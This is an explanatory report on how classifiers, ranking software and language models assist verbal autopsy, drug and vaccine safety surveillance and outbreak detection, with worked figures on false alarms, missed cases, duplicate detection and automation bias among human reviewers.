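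Supporters can also cite *Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death* (Murray, Lozano and colleagues, 2014), which tested algorithms and physicians on 12,535 deaths with reliably established causes. On the same population measure as in the Indian trial, three algorithms, including Tariff, the method behind SmartVA, scored 76% to 77% for adults, compared with 68% for physicians. InterVA-4 scored lowest, at 62.5%.

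### Neither side has a firm reference standard

The Indian trial almost reversed that ranking, largely because the two studies used different standards. Murray and colleagues compared each method with a cause established from medical evidence, which is a better standard than a physician's reading of an interview. But that evidence came from health facilities, and people who die there may differ from those who die at home in their education, infections and the symptoms their families report. The successful algorithms were also trained on other deaths from the same collection, so the test may have overestimated how well they would perform in a village.

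The trial studied the right kind of deaths, but their true causes were unknown. It used physicians' opinions as its standard, which favours other physicians even when they share a mistake. Jha and colleagues acknowledged that calling their physicians a gold standard would be misleading.

Later work faces the same trade-off. Benara, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of methods for assigning causes of death from verbal autopsies*, compared physicians with newer versions of the algorithms, using 2,120 reference cases from five Delhi hospitals. The evidence for these cases is better than a village interview can provide, but the cases again come only from hospitals.

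Conventional autopsies could provide a firmer answer. In Brazil, *Validation of physician certified verbal autopsy using conventional autopsy* compared a physician's reading of each interview with a pathologist's findings, and neither doctor knew the other's conclusion. Doing this for a random sample of home deaths, and running algorithms on the same interviews, would test physicians and algorithms fairly. It would also be expensive, and many families would probably refuse an autopsy.

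### Language models

The older algorithms make little use of the family's narrative, which can show the order of events or whether the person sought treatment. A language model could use it much as a physician does. For example, if the family says "he was well until he fell from the roof," an injury is a much more likely cause of death than a later fever alone would suggest.

In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, on 11,978 deaths of adults, children and newborns. They also tested a classifier based on numerical representations of text, and ensembles that combine several methods. They concluded that such approaches could substantially improve accuracy, but described their system as a proof of concept.

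Their data came from the same collection of health-facility deaths that Murray and colleagues used, so the result may not apply to deaths at home. The collection has also been public for years, so GPT-5's training data might have included parts of it, which would make the test too easy.

The Indian trial's records would provide a harder test. The physicians' group includes thousands of narratives about deaths that mostly happened at home, each coded independently by two doctors. Researchers could give a language model the same forms, with and without the narratives, and measure how much the families' words improve its agreement with the physicians. They would still need autopsies or good medical records for at least some of the deaths to find out whether the model was right when it disagreed.

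## Reports of harm after vaccines and medicines

While a verbal autopsy starts with a death and looks for its cause, drug-safety staff start with a suspected cause, a medicine or vaccine, and must work out whether it contributed to a patient's illness. This work, known as pharmacovigilance, relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors and companies send in when someone falls ill after taking a product.

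The staff look for signals, which are pieces of information suggesting that a product may cause a previously unknown harm, or a known harm in a new way. They don't use the reports to calculate how often a harm occurs, so it doesn't help if errors cancel out in a total.

### What a report can show

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone, whether or not they think the vaccine caused the harm. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a study of VAERS reports that mention hepatitis. The study could not show whether any vaccine raises the risk of hepatitis, partly because the data don't include the number of doses given. The diagnoses were also uncertain, because the study included any report coded with the term.

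Some people will fall ill after a vaccination by chance. Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, and a nerve disease normally affects one person in 100,000 each year. About 12 of them would develop the disease within six weeks even if the vaccine were harmless, so 12 reports would not be evidence that the vaccine causes the disease. A harmful product can also have few reports, because many people never send one.

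One detailed report can be strong evidence. For example, a patient's liver tests might become abnormal two weeks after she starts a drug, return to normal when she stops, and become abnormal again when she restarts. If her doctor has also ruled out viral hepatitis, a reviewer would learn more from her report than from a thousand that give only the drug's name and the words "liver problem".

### Intake, coding and seriousness

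The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, covering products from drugs to pet food. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. In its announcement, the FDA listed the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) among the systems being replaced, but added that AEMS displays VAERS data and that the FDA still manages VAERS jointly with the CDC. Faster publication helps outside researchers, but it could also lead people to count reports before anyone has checked them.

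Many reports come from drug companies, which must search medical journals for cases involving their products. *BioDEX* (2023), which introduced a dataset for automating this work, explains that companies search very broadly because regulators can fine them for missing a report. Staff without clinical training usually flag possible cases and give priority to serious ones, which have strict reporting deadlines. Clinicians then review and refine the details before the company submits the report.

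Each report also needs standard codes for the drugs and the harms. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) convened regulators, companies and academics to write guidance on such tasks. Their guidance, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), suggests that software could code reports and remove personal data with little human intervention. The FDA says AEMS includes AI tools that remove such data and digitize reports.

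Errors about seriousness can do more damage, because a serious case that software labels non-serious may wait in the wrong queue. CIOMS suggests that if a program starts making this mistake, staff could review every report it labelled non-serious until they find and fix the problem.

### Finding two reports about one patient

A patient and her doctor may both report the same reaction, and several companies may report it from the same journal article. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* cites an estimate that 2.5% of reports sent to the World Health Organization's global database between 2000 and 2010 were duplicates. The figure was higher for cases from published literature (11%) and for deaths (5%), which are among the reports that reviewers care about most.

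Software can't find every duplicate report by looking for identical records. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* found that duplicates in the FDA's drug database often differed in key fields. Nearly identical reports may also describe different people, such as two people vaccinated at the same school on the same day.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains the global database, VigiBase, which held 44 million reports in January 2026. Checking every report against every other for duplicates would mean comparing about 970 trillion pairs. The Centre has used a program called vigiMatch to find duplicates for more than a decade. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) tested a new version that they developed at the Centre.

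vigiMatch considers only pairs that share at least one drug and one broad class of harm. It then scores how well the patients' age and sex, the drugs, the harms and the dates match. The score for a match is based on a likelihood ratio:

score = log(probability of the match if both reports describe one case / probability if they are unrelated)

A match on a rare drug counts for more than a match on a common one. Suppose one in 10,000 reports worldwide mentions a certain drug. If two reports mention it, the ratio is roughly 10,000. But if both come from a country where one report in ten mentions the drug, the ratio should be only about 10. The old version used worldwide frequencies everywhere, so it greatly overrated matches on drugs that were common in one country but rare worldwide. The new version uses the country's own frequencies when both reports come from the same country.

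The new version also takes dates from the written narrative and has separate models for drugs and vaccines. A linear support vector machine weights the scores and adds them up, so staff can see which details led it to classify a pair as duplicates. Another rule rejects any pair whose age, sex and dates, taken together, count against a match.

Barrett and colleagues ran both versions on all the reports from three countries, and a doctor checked 15 of the pairs each version flagged in each country.

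| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports in VigiBase | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Reports the old version would remove | 5,679 | 860 | 28 |
| Reports the new version would remove | 286 | 120 | 17 |
| Real duplicates in 15 pairs, old version | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Real duplicates in 15 pairs, new version | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The old version would have removed 30% of the reports from country A, but the doctor found no real duplicates in the sample of 15 pairs. Although the sample is small, most of those removals would almost certainly have been wrong. They could also have hidden a signal specific to that country.

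Across VigiBase, 54% of the pairs of drug reports flagged by the new version were real duplicates, compared with 41% for the old one. Each figure is based on only 100 pairs, so chance could explain the difference. There is stronger evidence that the new version misses fewer duplicates. On lists of known duplicates, most of them from national regulators, it found 40% to 86% of the pairs of drug reports, compared with 24% to 53% for the old one.

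The new vaccine model did better still, finding 80% to 85% of known duplicates, and 92% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. The Centre had stopped using the old version on vaccine reports because of its false alarms. The study left out reports about COVID-19 vaccines, so it doesn't show how the model would perform in another vaccination campaign on that scale.

At the rate measured in the study, the new version would flag roughly 1.8 million pairs among 27 million drug reports, far too many for people to check. An earlier evaluation found that reviewers overwhelmed by false alarms dismissed some real duplicates. At the FDA, safety reviewers check the suggested duplicates within the smaller set of cases they are studying. One reviewer said the software found cases people would have missed, but someone still had to screen the matches.

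### Screening by numbers

Nobody knows how many people took a product without harm, so statisticians compare its reports with reports about other products. One simple measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular harm divided by the same share for all other drugs.

Suppose 3 of the 500 reports on a new drug (0.6%) mention liver failure, compared with 0.1% of the reports on other drugs. The ratio is 6, which might well prompt an investigation. If the three reports turn out to describe one patient, the ratio falls to about 2 and rests on a single case. But if they describe three different patients and software wrongly merges them, the error would hide a possible signal.

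Finding the same pattern in a second database may add little evidence, because both sets of figures may come from the same patients. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) notes that VigiBase includes reports from the FDA's drug database and its European counterpart, EudraVigilance.

Reporting habits also change. On 8 October 2026, the US health department announced new measures on vaccine injuries (Gleeson, 2026, *HHS launches 4 new vaccine injury research, reporting initiatives*). They include an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Payment could bring in useful cases that busy doctors would otherwise not report. But a later rise in reports wouldn't by itself show that vaccines had become more dangerous.

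A high ratio is a reason for experts to read the case reports. They compare the cases with the drug's known effects and with evidence from outside the database, and may ask for a separate study. A low ratio doesn't rule out a reaction, particularly if the best evidence is in one or two reports.

### Extracting facts and ranking reports

The most useful details are usually in the narrative, the written account of what happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) reviews a decade of FDA attempts to help its reviewers use them. The first programs relied mainly on written rules to find signs of two rare conditions in VAERS reports: anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Later versions also extracted the timing, the products taken and other possible explanations.

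This kind of program can save a reviewer from searching a long narrative for the date a patient started a drug. The reviewer still has to judge what the facts mean and whether an important one is missing, such as a hepatitis test result that the program can't extract because the doctor never mentioned it.

Other FDA researchers trained a logistic regression model to predict which reports would be worth reading. They counted a report as useful if reviewers had included it in a case series supporting a change to a drug's label. This definition is sensible and practical, but any important case that reviewers had overlooked would be labeled unhelpful in the training data.

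Ball and colleagues concluded that such models could help reviewers sort reports but were not good enough to use without an expert checking their predictions. The safety of a ranking depends on whether reviewers read the reports at the bottom. A poor ranking only delays the review of important reports if reviewers eventually read everything, but if they read only the top tenth, some important reports may never be reviewed.

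A 2026 study of breast cancer drugs shows how many relevant reports that cutoff could miss. *Drug-specific safety signal prioritization of antibody-drug conjugates in breast cancer* trained models on 5,288 FDA reports and tested them on 8,241 later ones for 11 preselected kinds of harm. The models did best on eye damage, reports of which were 3.39 times as common in the top-ranked tenth as in the whole test set. That tenth therefore contained about 34% of the eye-damage reports, and the other 66% ranked lower. Models built around a fixed list of harms are also poorly suited to finding unexpected ones.

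### Deciding whether the product was to blame

In causality assessment, a reviewer judges how likely it is that the product caused the harm in a particular case. The reviewer considers the timing, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the product. A common scale, developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala centre, includes the categories certain, probable, possible and unlikely.

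Experts often disagree about whether a drug caused a reported harm. In one FDA study, three reviewers sorted reports into two groups: the drug was at least a possible cause, or it was unlikely or impossible to assess. All three agreed on only 61% of reports, which means that two reviewers agreed on 74% on average, compared with about 91% for the autism network's clinicians.

The FDA's safety reviewers were far more willing to accept software for finding duplicate reports than for judging causes. A reviewer can quickly compare two reports that the software has matched, but checking its judgement about causality means doing most of the assessment again. The software also couldn't use everything the reviewer knew, and it did not explain its conclusions well enough. Ball and colleagues argue that experts have not yet fully spelled out how they make these judgements, which makes it hard to design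 or test software to do the same.

Researchers are now trying language models. Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, studied medical models and different ways of instructing them. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, published in July 2026, applied the standard scale to FDA reports. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) uses several cooperating programs that look up relevant information.

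High agreement with experts would not show that such a system can find new dangers. A language model was probably trained on the labels of well-known drugs, so it could rate a familiar side effect "probable" without using the details of the case. The labels would not help it with a new signal, which is by definition not on them. CIOMS recommends testing signal-detection methods on historical signals, because reports of established side effects follow different patterns. For a language model, the signals would also need to have emerged after its training data ended.

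### Why missing a rare case matters most

Suppose 20 of 100,000 new reports describe an unknown reaction in useful detail. The table compares two programs that choose reports for experts to read.

| | Program that calls every report routine | Program with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Useful reports found | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Reports sent to experts | 0 | 1,018 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.98% | 99.00% |

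The useless program has higher accuracy than the other program, even though the other program lets experts find 90% of the useful reports by reading only 1% of all reports. Fewer than one in 50 of the reports they read is useful.

vigiMatch is a real example of the same problem. The new version wrongly flagged only 46 of 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports, an almost perfect specificity. But real duplicates are so rare that those 46 errors made up nearly half of the pairs it flagged.

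Researchers often add true cases to a test set because a random sample would contain almost none. CIOMS accepts this but warns that the results may not carry over to routine use. For example, if half the test reports were useful, 99% of those flagged by the second program in the table would be useful, compared with under 2% in routine use.

Random audits are not much help here, as with rare injury causes. The second program misses two useful reports among the roughly 99,000 it rejects, and an audit of 300 would almost certainly include neither. If missing a useful report is as bad as doing 10,000 reviews, the lower cutoff under Chow's rule is a probability of 0.0001. By the rule of three, staff would have to read 30,000 rejected reports and find no missed cases to show that the rate of missed cases was below 0.0001.

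Correcting the total would not recover what the doctors wrote in the two missed reports. If one of them describes the patient whose liver tests became abnormal again when she restarted the drug, the program has missed the best evidence in the database.

### How much human oversight

The CIOMS guidance, published in December 2025, recommends more human oversight where an error could do more harm and where the software has more influence on the decision. For example, a missed duplicate in a large database usually has little effect on patients, while a late warning about a drug that millions of people take could be disastrous. This distinction is reasonable for duplicates that software misses, but the African results show that wrongly merging or removing reports can be more serious.

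The guidance describes several kinds of oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in each decision, as when an expert makes the final judgement on causality. With a "human on the loop", the software works more independently while people monitor it, for example by checking samples of its coding. A "human in command" decides whether and how to use the system. The terms are not precise. CIOMS describes "on the loop" in one place as checking the machine's result and in another as helping to design the system and monitoring its operation.

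Organizations can start by having people check a large share of the output, then reduce that share as the software proves reliable. If they leave people out of a process entirely, they should justify this with a risk assessment. CIOMS also warns that language models can produce convincing but false statements, and that people are more likely to overlook errors when errors are very rare.

American and European regulators take a similar approach. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed judging a model's risk by its influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong one. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper singles out uses that could endanger patients or strongly affect a regulator's decision. The two agencies issued common principles for AI in medicine development in January 2026, as Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) notes. (Companies also have to consider general laws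 on AI, including the EU's.)

Under the FDA's approach, a ranking program has little influence if experts still read every report and the program only changes the order. If a backlog builds up and the experts stop reading the lower-ranked half, staff would have to answer the FDA's two questions again, even though the software has not changed.

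## Outbreak signals: sorting news reports and statistical alarms

Outbreak staff also look for signals, but they usually have less time than drug-safety staff because an infection can spread while they investigate. Most of the systems described so far sort records that each describe one person, whereas an outbreak signal suggests that something may be happening to a group of people. The signal may turn out to be a false alarm. There may be no case definition yet, and far more material arrives each day than people can read.

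Some systems search news articles and other public reports for signs of outbreaks. Others look for unusual numbers in health data, such as a sudden rise in calls about fever. Each can find possible outbreaks that the other misses. One traveller with Ebola would hardly change a city's count of fevers but would quickly make the news. A few hundred extra cases of diarrhoea across a region might show up in the data before any journalist noticed.

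### From a news article to a confirmed outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO) leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that gathers public information about possible health threats. Its sources include news sites and ProMED, a network whose moderators check and share reports of disease. Software collects new items, groups copies of the same story, and labels each item with the diseases and places it mentions. Analysts then read the items in their area and discard most of them. If an event looks serious, WHO asks the government concerned whether it is real. Under the International Health Regulations, the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

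Mistakes in grouping can mislead analysts, as they do with duplicate drug reports. Counting forty reprints of one story separately can make a rumour look like a widespread outbreak, while merging stories about two neighbouring towns can hide the spread of the disease.

Other news-based systems also leave the final check to people. BEACON, at Boston University, uses AI to search sources such as regional newspapers, radio and social media. According to Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026), trained professionals verify each signal before BEACON shares it, and its analysts work in 13 countries and cover 21 languages. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) is preparing a multilingual platform called Epi+ for nine pilot countries in 2027, according to its *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026).

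In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), a WHO official in Africa credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Epidemic intelligence includes people and procedures as well as software, so the figure doesn't show how much a classifier contributed.

### Extracting facts from outbreak reports

To compare outbreaks, researchers need the facts in a table rather than in prose. Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025), in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, tried to build one at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They used WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a series of more than 3,000 reports that began in 1996.

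Three language models read each report and extracted the disease, the country, the date, and the numbers of cases and deaths. The software then took a majority vote. If the models gave 15, 17 and 15 cases, it recorded 15. Before comparing names, it had to match terms that meant the same thing, such as "MERS-CoV" and "Middle East respiratory syndrome".

The researchers tested the method on 171 reports that experts had already annotated.

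| Fact | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Country | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| Date | 92.8% | 81.3% |
| Disease | 79.4% | 98.8% |
| Confirmed cases | 78.8% | 59.1% |

About one in five of the case counts the method found was wrong, and it missed about four in ten of the counts it should have found. The experts had not annotated deaths, so the researchers could not test the method on death counts, but they expected similar results.

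Voting helped with only one of these problems. For case counts, the best single model in the group had a positive predictive value of 72.2% and a sensitivity of 59.0%. Voting raised the positive predictive value by almost seven percentage points but left sensitivity practically unchanged, because it can remove an error made by one model but can't recover a number that most of the models missed.

Case counts are also hard to combine. Suppose one report gives 15 cases, and another a week later gives 22, including the first 15. A program that reads both correctly but adds them gets 37 instead of 22. Such repeats may help explain why the extracted yearly totals for MERS, a respiratory disease, did not closely match WHO's official figures for Saudi Arabia. The slope of the line relating the two would be 1 if they matched exactly, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.62. Consoli and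 colleagues suspected that early reports had included unconfirmed cases. Leaving out 2013 narrowed the gap, but the upper end of the interval was still only 0.69.

The dataset also names diseases inconsistently. It lists 570 events as "avian influenza" and another 51 as "H5N1", a type of avian influenza, so a search for only the first name would miss the other 51.

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may well do better. Researchers also use AI to collect outbreak facts from scientific papers. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a review that combines 1,104 outbreak records from 490 publications. Even a 5% error rate would leave about 55 records with errors.

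### Judging the risk

Even if a program extracted every fact correctly, an analyst would still have to judge which outbreaks matter. For example, a local newspaper might report that three members of one family have died of pneumonia. If the program records 30 deaths, an analyst can find the mistake by opening the article, but if it records three and classifies the story as routine, the analyst may never open it. Whether the deaths are routine may depend on something missing from the article, such as whether the family kept poultry.

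The JRC test measured only extraction errors. Disease Outbreak News would also be a poor source for testing risk judgements, because WHO staff have already chosen the events that deserve a report. A program tested on those reports would have almost no unimportant events to reject.

The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026), commenting on more recent exploratory research, says that AI can help combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review, but that human oversight is essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. A month earlier, the centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives* gave some of the reasons. Language models can invent facts, they adapt slowly to new knowledge, and it is hard to see how they reach an answer.

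The time saved may be modest if a person still has to check the result. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a small randomized trial in Japan, in which five experienced reviewers extracted facts from scientific articles about mpox. They took an average of 27.5 minutes with summaries from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, and 34.5 minutes without. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and articles, the saving was 7.9 minutes. But the trial had only 20 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3, so the model may have saved no time.

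### A hundred alarms a day in England

Statistical systems use past data to estimate how many cases to expect and set a threshold above that number. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* explains that a count above the threshold produces a signal, and that epidemiologists then have to investigate whether it is a possible outbreak or a false positive.

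England's service uses syndromic surveillance, which counts symptoms instead of waiting for confirmed diagnoses. Its data come from a telephone health line, family doctors and emergency departments. Every day, software checks more than 12,000 series of numbers, such as counts of calls about diarrhoea in one region.

With so many series, false alarms are unavoidable. If each of 12,000 series has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold on an ordinary day, they will produce about 120 alarms that day without any outbreak. The English service produced about 100 alarms a day when Lake, Colón-González and colleagues studied it in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (2019).

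An analyst first scored each alarm on four criteria, including its size and whether several data sources showed the same rise. If the total was high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually reviewed the alarm as well, considering, for example, whether the illness was unusually severe or concentrated in one age group. Staff then issued an alert, monitored the situation, or took no action. Of 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015, they issued alerts for 62 and monitored 380.

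Lake and colleagues trained five classifiers to predict these decisions. One was naive Bayes, the method used for injury codes. Two others, tree-augmented naive Bayes and multinets, accounted for relationships between inputs. The last two modified these methods to make the rare outcomes easier to choose. The table shows what would have happened if staff had read only the alarms that the program labelled "alert" or "monitor".

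| Classifier | Alarms left for staff | Alerts dropped, of 62 | Monitored alarms dropped, of 380 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive Bayes | 864 | 8 | 69 |
| Tree-augmented | 448 | 14 | 141 |
| Tree-augmented, lower cutoffs | 653 | 11 | 98 |
| Multinet | 343 | 32 | 206 |
| Multinet, weighted towards alerts | 1,266 | 2 | 57 |

Naive Bayes agreed with staff on 99.1% of alarms, but a program that dismissed every alarm would have agreed on 99.3%.

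Lake and colleagues recommended naive Bayes because it correctly labelled 32 of the 62 alerts, more than any other classifier. But if the program is used only to select which alarms people read, confusing "alert" with "monitor" doesn't matter, since they would read both. The weighted multinet would then have been safer because it would have dropped two alerts instead of eight, though staff would have had about 400 more alarms to read over more than two years.

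In theory, either program would have let staff ignore about 98% of alarms, but it would have saved much less work than that because staff still had to make some of the assessments it used as inputs. These included whether the analyst had called in a consultant, which was the most informative input, and the consultant's total score. The researchers proposed the program as an aid for staff, particularly new analysts, and not as a replacement.

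The decisions it learned from were also uncertain. The decision field was blank in 66,913 of the 67,505 records, and the researchers counted a blank as no action. They acknowledged that the recorded decisions might be wrong.

Staff had also added about 0.1% of the events by hand (roughly 70, about as many as the alerts) after noticing something that had not set off an alarm. A program that only sorted the automatic alarms would never have received these events.

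### Ranking five million numbers

Thresholds become even less practical with more data. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University monitors up to 5 million data points a day, including cases, hospital admissions and deaths. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its reviewers would get up to 50,000 false alarms a day.

Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) report in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* that when the group tried using thresholds, it got tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers abandoned the alerts and looked through charts instead, guided partly by the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

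The group replaced the thresholds with a ranking. Its program scores each data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect, then ranks the points in one list, with the most unusual first. Reviewers work down the list until the items no longer seem worth reviewing. Unlike a list of alarms, the ranking also helps them tell whether a day is quiet or a threshold is badly set.

In an earlier test, reported in *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (2024), experts read the top 20 to 25 points each day and marked an average of six as worth investigating, compared with none or one when volunteers searched by hand. Joshi and colleagues then added filters, maps and other tools and followed the reviewers for three months. The reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had with the charts. They were about five times as fast as with a basic display of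 the ranking, so the added tools probably accounted for part of the gain.

The 54-fold increase shows that reviewers could record events much faster, but it does not establish that they caught more of the outbreaks that mattered. The study didn't measure how many important events they missed, and many of the events they recorded were faults in the data, which are useful to find but are not outbreaks. Only a handful of reviewers took part. The article describes the increase as a comparison with alert-based monitoring, but the reviewers had abandoned the alerts and were searching by hand.

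The people who relied on Delphi's data did not want a fully automated system. A change in how hospitals record admissions can cause a sharp rise in the data that looks like an outbreak. A reviewer who knows about the change can recognize this at once, while a program might take several days to adapt. Public behaviour can mislead a program too. *AI-driven epidemic intelligence* reports that Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from internet searches, came to greatly overestimate it, partly because news coverage changed what people searched for.

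### Diseases that nobody has seen before

A classifier trained on past decisions learns which signals staff usually dismissed. Suppose the first patients with a new lung infection cause a small rise in calls about coughs in one city in January. The training data contain thousands of similar alarms, nearly all caused by ordinary winter infections, so the classifier gives the new alarm a 0.1% probability of being important. That score may be well calibrated, since 999 of every 1,000 such alarms are unimportant, but the alarm caused by the new infection gets the same score as the others.

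Lake and colleagues thought their program missed many alerts because staff had used information they never recorded. For example, a consultant might treat an alarm differently after hearing from a hospital doctor that several patients had strange lung scans. Regular retraining can help with drift, but nobody can train a program to detect a new disease until someone has recognized it and labelled some examples, which is too late for an early warning.

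News classifiers can have a similar problem, because a new disease has no name to search for. When Consoli and colleagues summarized their dataset, they removed entries with missing disease and country names, leaving 2,384 of about 2,900 events. This is reasonable in a table of common diseases, but in a warning system the same step could remove the reports of unexplained illness that analysts most need to see. A safer rule would send every report of unexplained deaths to a person, whatever its score.

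Delphi's ranking partly avoids the problem because it measures how unusual a number is and doesn't learn from past dismissals. Joshi and colleagues argue that alarms tuned to match reviewers' expectations mostly catch the kinds of events that reviewers already know about. But the ranking can't detect a new disease until the disease changes a count, and the first ten cases in a large country may not change one.

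### Finding out whether the outbreak is real

A classifier can identify what an article claims or how unusual a number is, but it can't confirm that anyone is infected. Ten newspapers may repeat the same rumour without any evidence from a patient. A call to the local hospital might reveal that the patients had eaten spoiled food, or that emergency visits rose because another hospital had closed.

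If the hospital doesn't know the cause either, somebody has to take samples and test them. The Brussels Times' *EU labs bolster rare virus detection amid soaring epidemic risks* describes this testing during recent outbreaks of Bundibugyo ebolavirus and Andes virus, a type of hantavirus. Both are very rare in the EU, so officials first had to find out quickly which countries could test for them. In the Andes virus outbreak, specialist laboratories helped the countries concerned get what they needed for testing before the ship involved reached EU shores. An earlier alarm would have given those countries more time to prepare, but they would still have needed the tests to find out who was infected.

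## What human review catches and misses after a machine has sorted the records

Outbreak staff can often settle a doubtful signal with a laboratory test, but most other reviewers have only the records and the program's output. Semi-automated surveillance depends on these reviewers judging difficult records correctly, and the earlier worked example with 10,000 records assumed they always would.

Reviewers may accept a machine's wrong suggestion or disagree about hard cases, and staff who stop seeing ordinary records may lose skill. Reviewers' mistakes can also end up in the training data for the next program. Experiments on surveillance reviewers seem to be rare, so most of the evidence below comes from hospital coding, breast screening and colonoscopy. The effects could be larger or smaller in a health department.

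### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Hospital coding is the closest of these tasks to the work of a cancer registrar or injury coder. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, had 15 people each code 10 long and 10 short patient summaries. For only one of the two sets, each person had help from a program that offered five to seven possible codes per summary.

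Suggestions cut the median time for long summaries by 123 seconds, or 46%, but made no clear difference to the time for short ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long summaries and from 60% to 70% on short ones, though both gains could easily be due to chance. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight coders became more accurate with suggestions but no faster. Two of them did slightly worse, including the one who had scored highest without help. In the 13-week randomized trial in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, ten coding specialists worked faster with a language model without losing accuracy.

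An average gain can hide what happens when the suggestion is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong suggestions on 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

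| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a program suggested the wrong code for 50 of 1,000 records and reviewers responded as these radiologists did, the very experienced ones would correct about 23 of the errors and the inexperienced ones about 10. More than half of the errors would remain after the department had paid for all 1,000 reviews.

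The real proportion could be quite different. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI system was simulated, its error rate was far higher than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images without any suggestion.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, and experienced readers were better protected against the AI's false alarms. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called only 23% of those scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way.

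Reviewers can also miss something because a program didn't mark it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if software highlights the important passages in a long medical record, a reviewer could easily skip the rest.

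Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

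### Why hours saved lag behind records removed

Classifiers usually settle the easy records, which people read quickly anyway. Suppose a department has 10,000 records that take an average of three minutes each to read. If the program settles 7,500 and the other 2,500 take an average of six minutes each, reading time falls by only half, from 500 hours to 250.

| | Minutes per record | Hours before | Hours after |
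|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7,500 easy records | 2 | 250 | 0 |
| 2,500 difficult records | 6 | 250 | 250 |
| Audit of 600 easy records | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | 500 | 270 |

The program removes 75% of the records but saves only 46% of the hours, mainly because the records left for staff are the difficult ones, which always took six minutes each. Without the audit, it would save 50%. The estimate of time saved on injury reports in Toronto assumed that every visit takes 20 seconds, so it would be too high if the visits left for staff take longer than average.

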